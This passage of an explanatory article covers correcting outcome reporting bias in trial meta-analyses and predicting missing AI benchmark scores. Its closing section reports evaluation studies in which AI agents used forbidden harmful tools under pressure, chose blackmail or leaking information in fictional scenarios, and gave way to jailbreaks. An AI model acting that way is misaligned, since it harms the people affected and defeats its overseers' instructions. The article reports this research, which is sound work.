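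All six results were non-significant, but this is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. If the true improvement is 0.14 standard deviations, a trial with 100 patients in each group has only about a 17% chance of producing a significant result. Even without selective reporting, six such trials would all give non-significant results about a third of the time.

### Corrections that assume the selection rule

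Other methods assume a reporting equation instead of estimating one. Copas, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based sensitivity analysis for outcome reporting bias in the meta analysis*, start from the ORBIT grades. They assume that every missing benefit result with a high-risk grade was non-significant, and that results with a low-risk grade are missing for reasons unrelated to their values. A 2014 version had two more parameters for how reliable the grades are, and the analyst had to try different values of each.

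Each high-risk trial then adds one piece of information, the probability that a trial of its size would find nothing significant. If the true effect is $\theta$ and the trial's standard error is $s$, this is

$$\Phi(1.96 - \theta/s) - \Phi(-1.96 - \theta/s)$$

In the topiramate review, the six trials that reported freedom from seizures gave a pooled relative risk of 3.22. Burgwinkel and colleagues estimate from the number of patients in one missing trial, by Privitera, that its result would have had a standard error of about 0.87 on the log scale. That trial would have had a 73% chance of a non-significant result if the true relative risk were 3.22, and an 81% chance if it were 2.53. A smaller effect makes the missing result easier to explain but fits the published trials less well, so the method lowers its estimate until the loss of fit outweighs the gain. With five high-risk trials, the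 estimate falls from 3.22 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 8.14) to 2.53 (1.12 to 5.57).

For harms, Copas and colleagues assume that a suspicious missing result showed more harm in the treated group, whether or not the difference was significant. For example, only three trials reported speech difficulty, with a relative risk of 2.72 and a 99% interval from 0.61 to 12.21. Eight more trials were at high risk of reporting bias. Correcting for their unseen results raised the estimate to 3.98 and the lower limit to 1.39, which made the harm statistically significant. In simulations based on this review, the corrected estimates had a smaller mean squared error for all 14 outcomes, but the simulated trialists followed the correction's assumptions about reporting exactly.

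The 2018 guide by Kirkham and colleagues recommends the method because it uses grades that reviewers have already assigned. Copas and colleagues regard the corrected figure only as part of a comparison between two assumptions, and advise reviewers to publish it next to the uncorrected one.

Saracini and Held do not use the grades. The analyst chooses a selection function, which gives the probability of reporting a result with a given one-sided p-value, and the model applies it to every unreported result. In the simplest function, trialists report all significant benefits and nothing else. In another, they also report some non-significant results, with a probability that falls as the p-value rises. In a third, they withhold even some significant benefits. Saracini and Held show that the Copas method uses a version of the simplest function, with a two-sided p-value, and applies it only to the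 high-risk trials.

On the same topiramate data, Saracini and Held's corrections moved the estimate for freedom from seizures much further, and the interval now included the value for no effect. The different assumptions probably explain this. Under a two-sided rule, a hidden result must lie fairly close to zero, whereas a one-sided rule also allows it to show clear harm. Saracini and Held also treat all six unreported results as suspicious, including one from a trial of 209 patients that Copas and colleagues had rated low risk. Whether the drug significantly helps patients become free of seizures therefore depends on assumptions about the trials that did not report this outcome.

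In their simulations with 15 or 30 trials, such a correction removed the bias if the analyst used the same selection function as the simulated trialists. With five trials, even the right function only reduced the bias. The wrong functions tended to correct too little when trialists followed one rule and too much when they followed another. When results went missing by chance, the corrections made the treatment look less effective than it was, though not by much if the trials were similar.

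A cruder correction than the Copas method is to assume that every unreported effect was zero. Jackson, Balk and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Approaches to Assessing and Adjusting for Selective Outcome Reporting in Meta-analysis*. In 47 trials of one treatment, where 144 of 286 outcomes lacked usable data, it reduced the pooled effects about as much as the Copas method did. They warn that it may exaggerate the bias. It also can't help predict a single result, because it gives the same answer for every trial.

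van Aert and Wicherts (2023), in *Correcting for outcome reporting bias in a meta-analysis*, deal with a different habit, in which researchers measure one thing in several ways and publish only the largest effect. Their method estimates how much a study's outcomes vary and uses this as a predictor in a meta-regression. Its estimates came closest to the truth in simulations where the bias was greatest.

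### Stating the selection instead of estimating it

If an analyst cannot estimate from the data how strongly results affect reporting, they can assume a strength, calculate the prediction, and repeat this for other values. Burgwinkel and colleagues do this for two correlated outcomes. They assume that the log odds of reporting a result $y$ are $\alpha + \delta y$, and write that $\delta$ is "generally not identifiable from the data".

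The assumption leads to a very simple correction. The odds that a trial withholds a result are proportional to $e^{-\delta y}$, so the distribution of withheld results is the distribution of reported ones multiplied by $e^{-\delta y}$ and rescaled. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the exponent becomes

$$-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2v} - \delta y = -\frac{\left(y-(m-\delta v)\right)^2}{2v} + \text{constant}$$

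This is another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of $m - \delta v$. The analyst can make the ordinary prediction from trials that reported both outcomes and then subtract $\delta v$, without knowing $\alpha$ or the overall reporting rate.

$\delta$ is hard to choose because its meaning depends on the scale of the outcome. Burgwinkel and colleagues treat 0.5 as moderate selection. That value shifts Privitera's missing result, which has a variance of at least 0.76, by about 0.4. In the worked example with log hazard ratios, the predicted estimate has a variance of only 0.019, so the same value produces a negligible shift of 0.01.

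It is easier to ask how much the odds of reporting rise when a result is one standard deviation better than predicted. The shift, in standard deviations, is the natural logarithm of that odds ratio. In the worked example, the predicted estimate was −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.137. Negative values are favourable there, so selection moves the prediction upwards:

| Odds ratio for reporting, per standard deviation | Predicted log hazard ratio | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
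|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | −0.28 | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.99) |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.83 (0.64 to 1.09) |
| 5 | −0.06 | 0.94 (0.72 to 1.23) |
| 7.7 | 0 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.31) |

The table implies that the treatment probably helped unless each standard deviation multiplies the odds of reporting by more than 7.7. That would be very strong selection. Chan and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.4 between significant and non-significant efficacy outcomes, although that ratio compares two broad groups. But an odds ratio of 2 per standard deviation is quite plausible, and it is enough to make the interval include harm.

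For pooled averages, Burgwinkel and colleagues fill each gap 1,000 times with values from a bivariate model, then give more weight to the sets of values in which the missing results are poor. In their simulations, this usually reduced the bias, and it worked better when the outcomes were more strongly correlated. Some bias remained when the true effects varied greatly between trials. The method is also unstable in small meta-analyses. With six trials, the bivariate model failed to converge in 26% to 33% of attempts, compared with under 1% with 25 trials, even though they had supplied the true between-study variances and correlation.

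A worst-case bound needs even less. If trialists report a share $p$ of the results, the published average is furthest from the truth when they report the best ones. For equally precise trials with normally distributed results, it is then too high by $\sigma\phi(a)/p$, where $\Phi(a) = p$. Copas and Jackson developed a bound of this kind for unpublished trials. Williamson and Gamble (2007) adapted it in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, and recommend it over filling in the missing values as a first check on whether selective reporting could explain a conclusion.

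The bound is informative when few results are missing. In a meta-analysis of asthma trials, Williamson and Gamble had 17 reported results and one that was suspiciously missing, and the worst case changed the odds ratio only from 0.28 to 0.32. In a cancer example with five reported results and four missing, the worst case changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.96, which is almost no effect.

The same reasoning gives a worst case for withheld results, where the possible error is larger than for published ones. In the example with a prediction of 0.80 and a scatter of 0.6, suppose 90% of trials report the second outcome. The published results can then be too high by at most 0.12 on average, while the withheld ones could average as low as −0.25, which is 1.05 below the prediction.

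## Predicting missing benchmark scores of AI models

The trials in the earlier sections had two outcomes each. An AI model can have published scores on dozens of benchmarks, and any of them may help to predict a missing one. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses a direct extension of the bivariate formula. Smola first converts each score to standard deviations above or below its benchmark's average. If $A$ is the set of benchmarks with known scores $z_A$, the predicted score on another benchmark $j$ is

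$$\hat z_j = R_{jA}\,(R_{AA} + \lambda I)^{-1} z_A$$

Here $R_{jA}$ contains the correlations between benchmark $j$ and the known ones, and $R_{AA}$ contains the correlations among the known ones. The inverse stops two near-identical benchmarks from counting twice. The constant $\lambda$, which Smola sets to 0.01, replaces the within-study matrix in the general formula for trials. This assumes that every known score has an independent error of 0.1 standard deviations. With only one known score, the prediction is almost exactly that score multiplied by the correlation.

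### From one correlation to a few factors

This formula needs a correlation for every pair of benchmarks. A matrix with 133 benchmarks has 8,778 pairs, and many pairs have only a handful of AI models in common. A factor model gets round this by assuming that benchmarks are correlated because they all depend on the same few abilities. With two such factors, the standardised score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

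$$z_{mb} = v_{b1}u_{m1} + v_{b2}u_{m2} + e_{mb}$$

The $u$ terms are the AI model's levels on the two factors, and the $v$ terms, called loadings, measure how much the benchmark depends on each factor. The remainder $e_{mb}$ is specific to that AI model on that benchmark. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between benchmarks $b$ and $c$ is $v_{b1}v_{c1} + v_{b2}v_{c2}$. The 266 loadings, two per benchmark, then replace the 8,778 correlations.

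Knowing more scores improves a prediction, but only up to a limit. The next table assumes that every benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on a single shared factor, so any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.81.

| Known scores | Standard deviation of the prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.44 |

More known scores give a better estimate of the AI model's general level, but they contain no information about $e_{mb}$. A developer who withholds a score because it is unexpectedly poor is reacting to $e_{mb}$.

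### How AI models differ from trials

The assumption that studies are exchangeable is less plausible for AI models than for trials. A developer's successive models often share data and design, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models. When Smola held out a whole family of related models at a time, predictions for that family were usually worse than in ordinary tests.

Newer AI models also score higher on most benchmarks, and developers tend to report their scores on different benchmarks from those used for older models. Results across a set of trials don't improve steadily in this way unless treatments keep getting better.

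The same AI model can get different scores on the same benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeating a test changed the score by 1 to 3 points and using different test software changed it by more than 5 points. Some settings, such as a longer time to reason, can raise many of a model's scores together. The resulting correlation is like a within-study correlation, and it cannot be separated from the effect of real ability using a score matrix alone.

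Unlike log hazard ratios, percentage scores also have an upper limit. Two AI models that score 97% and 98% may differ a lot in ability, and a straight line fitted to raw scores could predict 104% for the next model.

Finally, sampling error varies greatly between benchmarks. For an AI model that gets 80% right, the usual binomial formula gives a standard error of 7.3 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 2.8 points on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it is 0.4 points. These figures are somewhat too high for comparing AI models that answer the same questions, since a hard set lowers every score. Meta-analysts would still give the three results very different weights, while the methods below mostly treat them alike.

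### How BenchPress fills in a score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed a predictor called BenchPress and tested it on public scores from May 2026. They collected scores from the announcements and technical documents of a few recent AI models, then did the same for every competitor mentioned there. They filled some gaps from leaderboards. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's announcement and used leaderboards last.

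The initial matrix had 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. The researchers merged near-duplicates, because otherwise one version's scores could be predicted by copying another's. They then kept only AI models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The final matrix has 84 AI models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of it. It is unclear how many of these scores come from the AI model's own developer, because the paper says about half in one place and about four in five in another.

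BenchPress fills the empty cells in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score $s$ to a logit, $\log(s/(100-s))$. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%.
2. It standardises each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It fits the equation below to the known scores and uses it for the missing ones.
4. It reverses the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

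The equation is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_{m} - \bar x) + (\bar x_{b} - \bar x) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all known scores, $\bar x_m$ the average for the AI model and $\bar x_b$ the average for the benchmark. Since standardisation has already set every benchmark's average to zero, the prediction is simply the AI model's average standing plus a two-factor correction. For example, an AI model might be 1.0 standard deviations above average on its known benchmarks, with a correction of −0.2 for the missing one. If that benchmark has an average logit of 0 (a score of 50%) and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 0.8, or 69%.

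The fitting procedure minimises the squared errors on the known scores, plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared values of $u$ and $v$. It solves for the AI models' values with the benchmark values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. The penalty keeps the correction small where there is little data to support it.

BenchPress does not apply this penalty to an AI model's average standing, which matters when the model has only one known score. The average is then that score, and the correction is zero. If the score is one standard deviation above average, BenchPress predicts that the model will also be one standard deviation above average on every other benchmark, whereas the bivariate formula would first multiply that one standard deviation by the correlation between the two benchmarks.

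Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because this gave the smallest errors on hidden scores. Two factors were still best on the logit scale when they removed the newest 17 AI models from the training data and predicted each one separately. They also found that two components explain over 90% of the variance in complete parts of the matrix. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six AI models, so five components would explain all its variance.

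All 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign on the first factor, which ranks AI models by general strength. The second factor has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each AI model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points from guessing each benchmark's average. When two AI models' actual scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predicted scores ranked them correctly 92% of the time. With an updated matrix from August 2026, which covers 129 AI models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

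The median error doesn't indicate how large the errors above it are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated 90% prediction intervals on hidden scores, and the intervals were about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction. The predictions will often be too imprecise to determine whether an unreported score was 60 or 75.

The language model GPT-5.5 predicted scores with a median error of 3.5 points when given scores from the five most similar AI models and the names of the AI models and benchmarks. Without the names, its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The names may have helped because some of the scores were in GPT-5.5's training data, which could not be true of a score that nobody published.

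Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a harder test on 27 AI models released between early 2025 and November 2025, when GPT-5.1 came out. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the others. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

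These figures underestimate the error on a missing score because they count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 "errors" are zero, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real ones, 0.5 points. The problem is smaller for AI models with more published scores. For the three with the most (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the median errors with ten known scores were 5.7, 4.2 and 4.2 points. The figure for five known scores is also less distorted, so an error of around five points is a more realistic expectation than 2.57.

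With one known score, BenchPress did hardly better than guessing the average would have done in the main test. This may be partly because it carries that score over in full to every other benchmark.

### What makes a prediction reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared prediction errors across benchmarks and AI models, and removed parts of the data to see which predictions got worse. Predictions for a benchmark were better when many AI models had scores on it, when those scores did not vary much, and when the matrix included another benchmark strongly correlated with it. Having other benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference.

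Predictions for AI models were more accurate when many scores were known, there was a close match elsewhere in the matrix, and the training data included recent releases. Scores were easier to predict for strong models and for those trained to reason step by step. An unusual model with few published scores is therefore the hardest to predict, and its developer may also have the most reason to withhold results.

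BenchPress uses a small neural network to estimate the error of each predicted score, based on how much data supports the prediction and how far the predictions of several other methods differ from it. Among the 20% of hidden scores whose predictions the network rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. For a particular missing score, the network's error estimate is more useful than the overall median error of 4.6 points.

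A high correlation between two particular benchmarks is weaker evidence. For almost every benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another with a correlation of at least 0.85, and the typical best match had a correlation of 0.97. But they picked each match from more than a hundred candidates, some of which had only five AI models in common with the benchmark being matched. GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web research, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five AI models had taken both. All five were among the strongest available, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against drawing any conclusion from the correlation. Small samples also produced extreme correlations in the simulated meta-analyses.

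### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a simpler model with one factor. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single capability score and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the AI model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is the steepness of the curve. The logit of the expected score is $a_b(C_m - D_b)$, which is linear in $C_m$. This is therefore a one-factor model on the logit scale, which BenchPress also uses.

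Epoch AI set the scale of the index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.1, for instance, their expected scores would be 18% and 62%. The estimate of a missing score is the value of the benchmark's curve at the AI model's capability. The index requires at least four benchmark scores for each AI model.

A single factor misses some real differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, which finds the weighted sums of benchmarks that capture the most variation. The first component, general capability, explained about half of the variance. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it had a clear pattern. AI models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such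 as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Four of the five AI models with the highest values on BenchPress's second factor are also Claude models, so the pattern is less likely to be noise. A one-factor model would therefore tend to overestimate the mathematics score of a Claude model from that period if most of its known scores were for agentic work.

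The same article gives two possible reasons why one factor explains so much. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that anything that improves it improves every score, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. The data would look much the same in either case, though according to the article, the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the second.

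The two explanations have different consequences for predicting a missing score. If the second is right, the correlations depend on developers putting work into every benchmark, and could fail for a benchmark that a developer neglected. That developer would also have a reason not to publish the score.

### How much of the correlation is progress over time

In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI included only benchmarks that had at least five AI models in common with each of the others, so some correlations come from very few observations.

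The benchmarks also cover different periods. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench only has results for models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that models released so close together may well rank differently on different benchmarks.

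An invented example shows how large this effect could be. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and AI models released at the same time have a correlation of only 0.3, the overall correlation is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$$

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.72, knowing an AI model's score on one reduces the standard deviation of the error in predicting its score on the other by 31%. But people who want to predict a missing score nearly always know when the model came out, and adding the other benchmark to a prediction based on release date would reduce the standard deviation by only 5%. So this correlation probably overstates how much a published score helps predict an unpublished one, and the correlation among AI models of similar age would be a better guide.

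Accuracy figures for the whole matrix have a similar weakness. The baseline that had an error of about 10 points guesses each benchmark's average and ignores when a model was released. A fairer baseline for BenchPress would be the average score of AI models released around the same time.

### Simpler and more flexible predictors

Smola tested the Gaussian formula from the start of this section on eleven score matrices. In each test, Smola held out a tenth of the AI models, treated their scores on a few chosen benchmarks as known, and measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in their other scores that the predictions explained. An $R^2$ of zero means that guessing the average would have done as well.

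Prediction accuracy depended mainly on how complete the matrix of scores was. One matrix had scores for 5,452 AI models on all 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. Five well-chosen subjects predicted the others with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but this is an easy case because the subjects are all parts of one test. Another matrix covered 118 AI models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, with 31% of the cells filled. The best $R^2$ with five benchmarks was 0.61 for this matrix.

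The formula failed on an early version of the BenchPress data, which covered 83 AI models and 49 benchmarks. Calculated from the estimated correlations, the $R^2$ for the five most predictive benchmarks was 0.76. When tested, it was −0.09, slightly worse than guessing the average. Part of the gap arose because many AI models had scores on only some of the five benchmarks. But Smola attributes the failure to the correlations, which were poorly estimated because too few AI models had scores on the same benchmarks.

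The good results for BenchPress came from a quite different test, so they don't necessarily conflict with this one. BenchPress could use half of each AI model's scores, about 15 on average, from any of the benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also reported the median error, which a few very large errors hardly affect, whereas $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few large ones can greatly lower it. A method that is usually close and sometimes far off can therefore have both a good median error and a poor $R^2$.

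*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters trained only on artificial matrices. Many of these matrices were built from a few factors, and their entries were missing in various patterns. MatrixFormer can then fill in a real matrix without further training. The artificial matrices work rather like a prior distribution, because the kinds of structure the network learned from them guide its predictions when the data are sparse.

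Saha and colleagues compared MatrixFormer with the Gaussian formula on four of Smola's matrices. Both methods received the same known scores, from up to 15 selected benchmarks. Errors are in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores:

| Score matrix | Cells filled | Gaussian formula | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.271 | 0.290 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.401 | 0.405 |
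| Early BenchPress data | 34% | 1.179 | 0.907 |
| Nine leaderboards | 31% | 0.717 | 0.608 |

MatrixFormer did better than the Gaussian formula only on the two sparse matrices. On the BenchPress data, the Gaussian formula was again about as good as guessing the average, while MatrixFormer removed around 40% of the squared error. Public scores of recent AI models are sparse, so a method with built-in assumptions about structure is the better choice for predicting them. When nearly every score is available, the Gaussian formula is just as good and much easier to check.

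### Why a hold-out test cannot show accuracy on withheld scores

As with trials, researchers can hide a score and test a prediction against it only if somebody has published that score. These tests therefore measure accuracy on the kind of result that people publish. The BenchPress intervals and error estimates have the same limitation, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos also derived them from hidden scores.

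This would not matter if scores were missing at random, as Smola's estimate of the correlations for sparse matrices assumes. Smola calls that assumption unlikely, because an AI model's age, developer and popularity all affect which benchmarks it has scores on. A predictor can adjust for age and developer if it is given them, but not for a decision to leave out a score because of its value.

In two invented situations, a hold-out test gives a median error of 4.6 points, the same as in the main BenchPress test. In the first, results scatter around the correct prediction with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and some go missing by accident. In the second, the standard deviation is 8 points, and developers withhold every result that falls more than 8 points below its prediction.

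| | Missing by accident | Poor results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all results around the prediction | 6.9 points | 8 points |
| Median error on hidden published scores | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Average overestimate of the missing scores | 0 | 14.5 points |

In the second situation, developers withhold 16% of the results, which average 12.2 points below the correct prediction. The published results average 2.3 points above it. A predictor fitted to the published results therefore predicts 2.3 points too high, and overestimates the withheld ones by 14.5 points on average. The hold-out test does not detect this, because withholding the worst scores also leaves the published ones closer together. Adding more published scores or using a better predictor would not help, since neither reveals what the withheld scores are.

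Saha and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this can matter, though they tested ordinary data tables rather than AI scores. They hid known values in different ways and measured how well MatrixFormer and eight other methods predicted them. On 42 small data sets, MatrixFormer's error was 0.86 when values went missing at random and 1.95 when the chance of going missing depended on the value itself. The errors of the other eight methods also more than doubled. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because they divided each error by the spread of the hidden values, which is smaller when mostly high or mostly low values are missing. But MatrixFormer still did much worse when missingness depended on the value, even though its training included matrices with such gaps.

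Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. Scores from independent testers avoid part of this problem. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish poor results as well as good ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on scores from HELM, a leaderboard that runs AI models on a large set of tests. The median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 from guessing each benchmark's median. This is evidence that the method can work on scores that developers did not select.

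But in that test, the scores used to fit the predictor also came from HELM. Someone estimating a withheld result has to fit the predictor largely to scores that developers chose to publish. A direct test would fit the predictor the same way, then compare its predictions with the scores an outside tester later found on benchmarks the developer had left out.

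## Whether safety results can be predicted from capability results

Researchers built BenchPress and the Epoch Capabilities Index mainly from tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or knowledge of pathogens, also measure skill, so a model that is good at ordinary coding and science will probably do well on them.

Propensity tests measure how a model behaves, including whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safety training). Greater capability could improve or worsen this behaviour, because a stronger model may understand the rules better but may also be better at finding ways round them.

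### How much a correlation helps

If a known score has a correlation of $r$ with a missing one, predicting the missing score from it instead of guessing the average multiplies the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The last column below applies this to a test on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Correlation | Standard deviation relative to guessing the average | Standard deviation of the error |
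|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 points |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 19.9 points |
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 17.9 points |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 13.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 8.7 points |

Two typical capability benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73. The median correlation between a benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index is 0.90, according to Epoch AI, though this figure is slightly inflated because the index uses the same benchmarks as inputs.

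A correlation of −0.45 is as useful for prediction as one of +0.45, as long as the analyst knows the sign. Most of the studies below report rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their scores. For normally distributed scores the difference is small (a rank correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.47), so the table is still a good guide.

### The 2024 "safetywashing" study

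In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score. They calculated this score's rank correlation with many safety benchmarks, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
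| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge (less is safer) | −0.88 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge (less is safer) | −0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |

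Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. They worried that developers could present general capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. Ordinary capability scores contain most of the information needed to predict a missing result on one of these benchmarks.

The strongest correlations in the table are for ETHICS and WMDP, which are tests of knowledge. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise a moral problem, and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons. The correlations are weaker for tests of behaviour, although the one for sycophancy would still have reduced the standard deviation of a prediction by about a quarter.

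The 26 models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Such a wide range inflates the correlations, as it does with benchmarks that cover many years. For example, if the correlation were 0.86 across all models, it would be about 0.49 among models that vary only a third as much in general capability.

### Propensity tests since 2025

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure willingness separately from skill. They wrote 5,874 tasks for AI agents on hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). In each task the agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, and the instructions warn it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then gets up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline.

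The share of tasks in which the agent used the harmful tool ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This share had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of answers. Knowing a model's rating would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the error in predicting its share by about half a percent.

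When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. A knowledge test like ETHICS would not have revealed the problem.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers. They measured capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. To test for misalignment, they had each model make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

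Across 21 models, the rank correlation between capability and how well the models avoided blackmail and leaks was about −0.45, so stronger models tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation was 0.07 among the new ones and −0.16 across all 40. The 95% intervals for the first 21 models (−0.85 to 0.09) and for all 40 (−0.54 to 0.22) both include zero, so the direction is uncertain. The relation may differ between the two groups of models, or the first figure may have been partly chance.

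The capability measure had some predictive value, with a correlation of 0.60 with the original models' success on 40 ordinary retail tasks. But models with very similar capability scores could behave quite differently. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in 19% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70%, and o3-mini in 99%.

The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was also unstable. Wang and colleagues put 50 forbidden requests into each of three published jailbreak templates. The correlation between capability and safe responses was 0.08 for the original models and 0.34 for an expanded set of 41 models (interval 0.03 to 0.60). In 2024, Ren and colleagues found negative correlations with other jailbreaks. Developers may since have given their stronger models more safety training, but this is a guess, because the two studies used different attacks and models.

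Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) covered more tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that could not separate the models or had formatting problems. They grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

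Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently gave similar rankings, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues point out that the tests are not necessarily bad, since a concept like bias may cover several different things. But an analyst predicting a safety result has to name the specific test, because "the model's safety score" is too vague a target.

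Sehwag, Wang, Desai and their colleagues all ran the tests themselves, so developers' decisions about what to publish cannot explain the weak correlations.

### Why the older and newer results are compatible

The 2024 study can seem to show that capability predicts safety, and the later ones that it doesn't, but much of the difference comes from which tests people call safety tests. Desai and colleagues again found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is better evidence about reasoning than about bias, yet it is often the only bias result in a commercial model release.

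Scoring rules can also create a correlation. AgentHarm, one of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, had the safest score.

Low capability can also make a model look unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes small models fine-tuned on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of them then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A weak model can therefore look safe on one test and unsafe on another, even though its tendency to do harm is the same.

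### Hacking and biology tests

General scores should be much more informative about dangerous capabilities. In the 2024 study, the correlations between capability and hazardous knowledge were 0.81 to 0.88. At least across a wide range of models, knowing a model's capability score would therefore reduce the standard deviation of its predicted hazardous-knowledge score to 48% to 59% of the original. But answering questions about hacking is easier than carrying out an attack, and recent evidence on practical tasks is mixed.

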